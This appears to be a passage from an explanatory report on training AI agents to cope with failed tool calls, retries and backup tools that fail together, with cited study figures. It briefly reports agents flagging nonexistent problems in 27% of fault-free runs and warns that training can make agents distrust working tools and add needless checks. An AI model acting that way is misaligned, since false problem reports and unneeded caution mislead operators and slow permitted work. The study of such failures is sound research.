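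Training examples can also favour one response. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes a customer-support model that, in 5% to 7% of cases, kept repeating a call that had returned nothing, even after the software told it that it had already made the call. The researchers built two versions of training examples with three identical calls, the last of which was rejected. In one version the agent learned to end the conversation after the rejection, and in the other it learned to carry on with the task. They excluded the inserted calls from what the model learned to imitate so that it would not learn to repeat them. Either response can be right after a second fault, depending on whether the agent has another way to complete the task. A training set therefore needs both kinds of case, and they should look alike until the agent investigates.

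An agent might also learn to distrust tools that work. If half of all backup tools fail in training but only one in twenty fails in use, the agent will make many unnecessary checks. Agents already report nonexistent problems, as they did in 27% of Kraishan's fault-free runs. Mixing in fault-free practice seems to help. In Bench2Robust, half of the training attempts had no faults. With the advice in its prompt, the trained model completed 63.9% of fault-free tasks, compared with 64.3% for the original model, and took 12.3 steps per task instead of 11.9. These results show little sign of extra caution, but they come from one small model after one training run, and the second faults were random rather than targeted.

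### Whether real faults come together

Training on second faults makes more sense if real faults tend to occur together. Iannillo and colleagues used a language model to classify public reports of problems with Model Context Protocol tools. Of the 13,824 failures in their fault profile, 91.3% were permanent, 8.0% came and went in bursts, and 0.75% were brief, single events.

These are shares of reported problems, not of all failed calls. People seldom report a timeout that disappears on the next attempt, and the researchers warn that their sources overrepresent lasting faults, so the true share of brief faults is probably much higher than 0.75%. Still, when a fault is permanent or part of a burst, an agent's retry is likely to fail for the same reason as the first call. This is enough to justify training agents for failed retries.

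The reports concern one tool at a time, so they do not justify the same training for failed backup tools. A backup fails together with the main tool if both depend on something that fails, as many AWS services depended on DynamoDB in October 2025. Suppose that a backup tool fails 5% of the time on its own, and that one in five first faults comes from a shared dependency that disables the backup too. The chance that the backup fails when the agent needs it is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 24%, almost five times the ordinary rate.

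A company that runs agents could measure this number from its own records by counting how often a call to the backup fails within a few minutes of the main tool failing. If the rate is close to 5%, training should concentrate on failed retries. If it is closer to 24%, agents will regularly find the backup broken too, and they should practise handling that.
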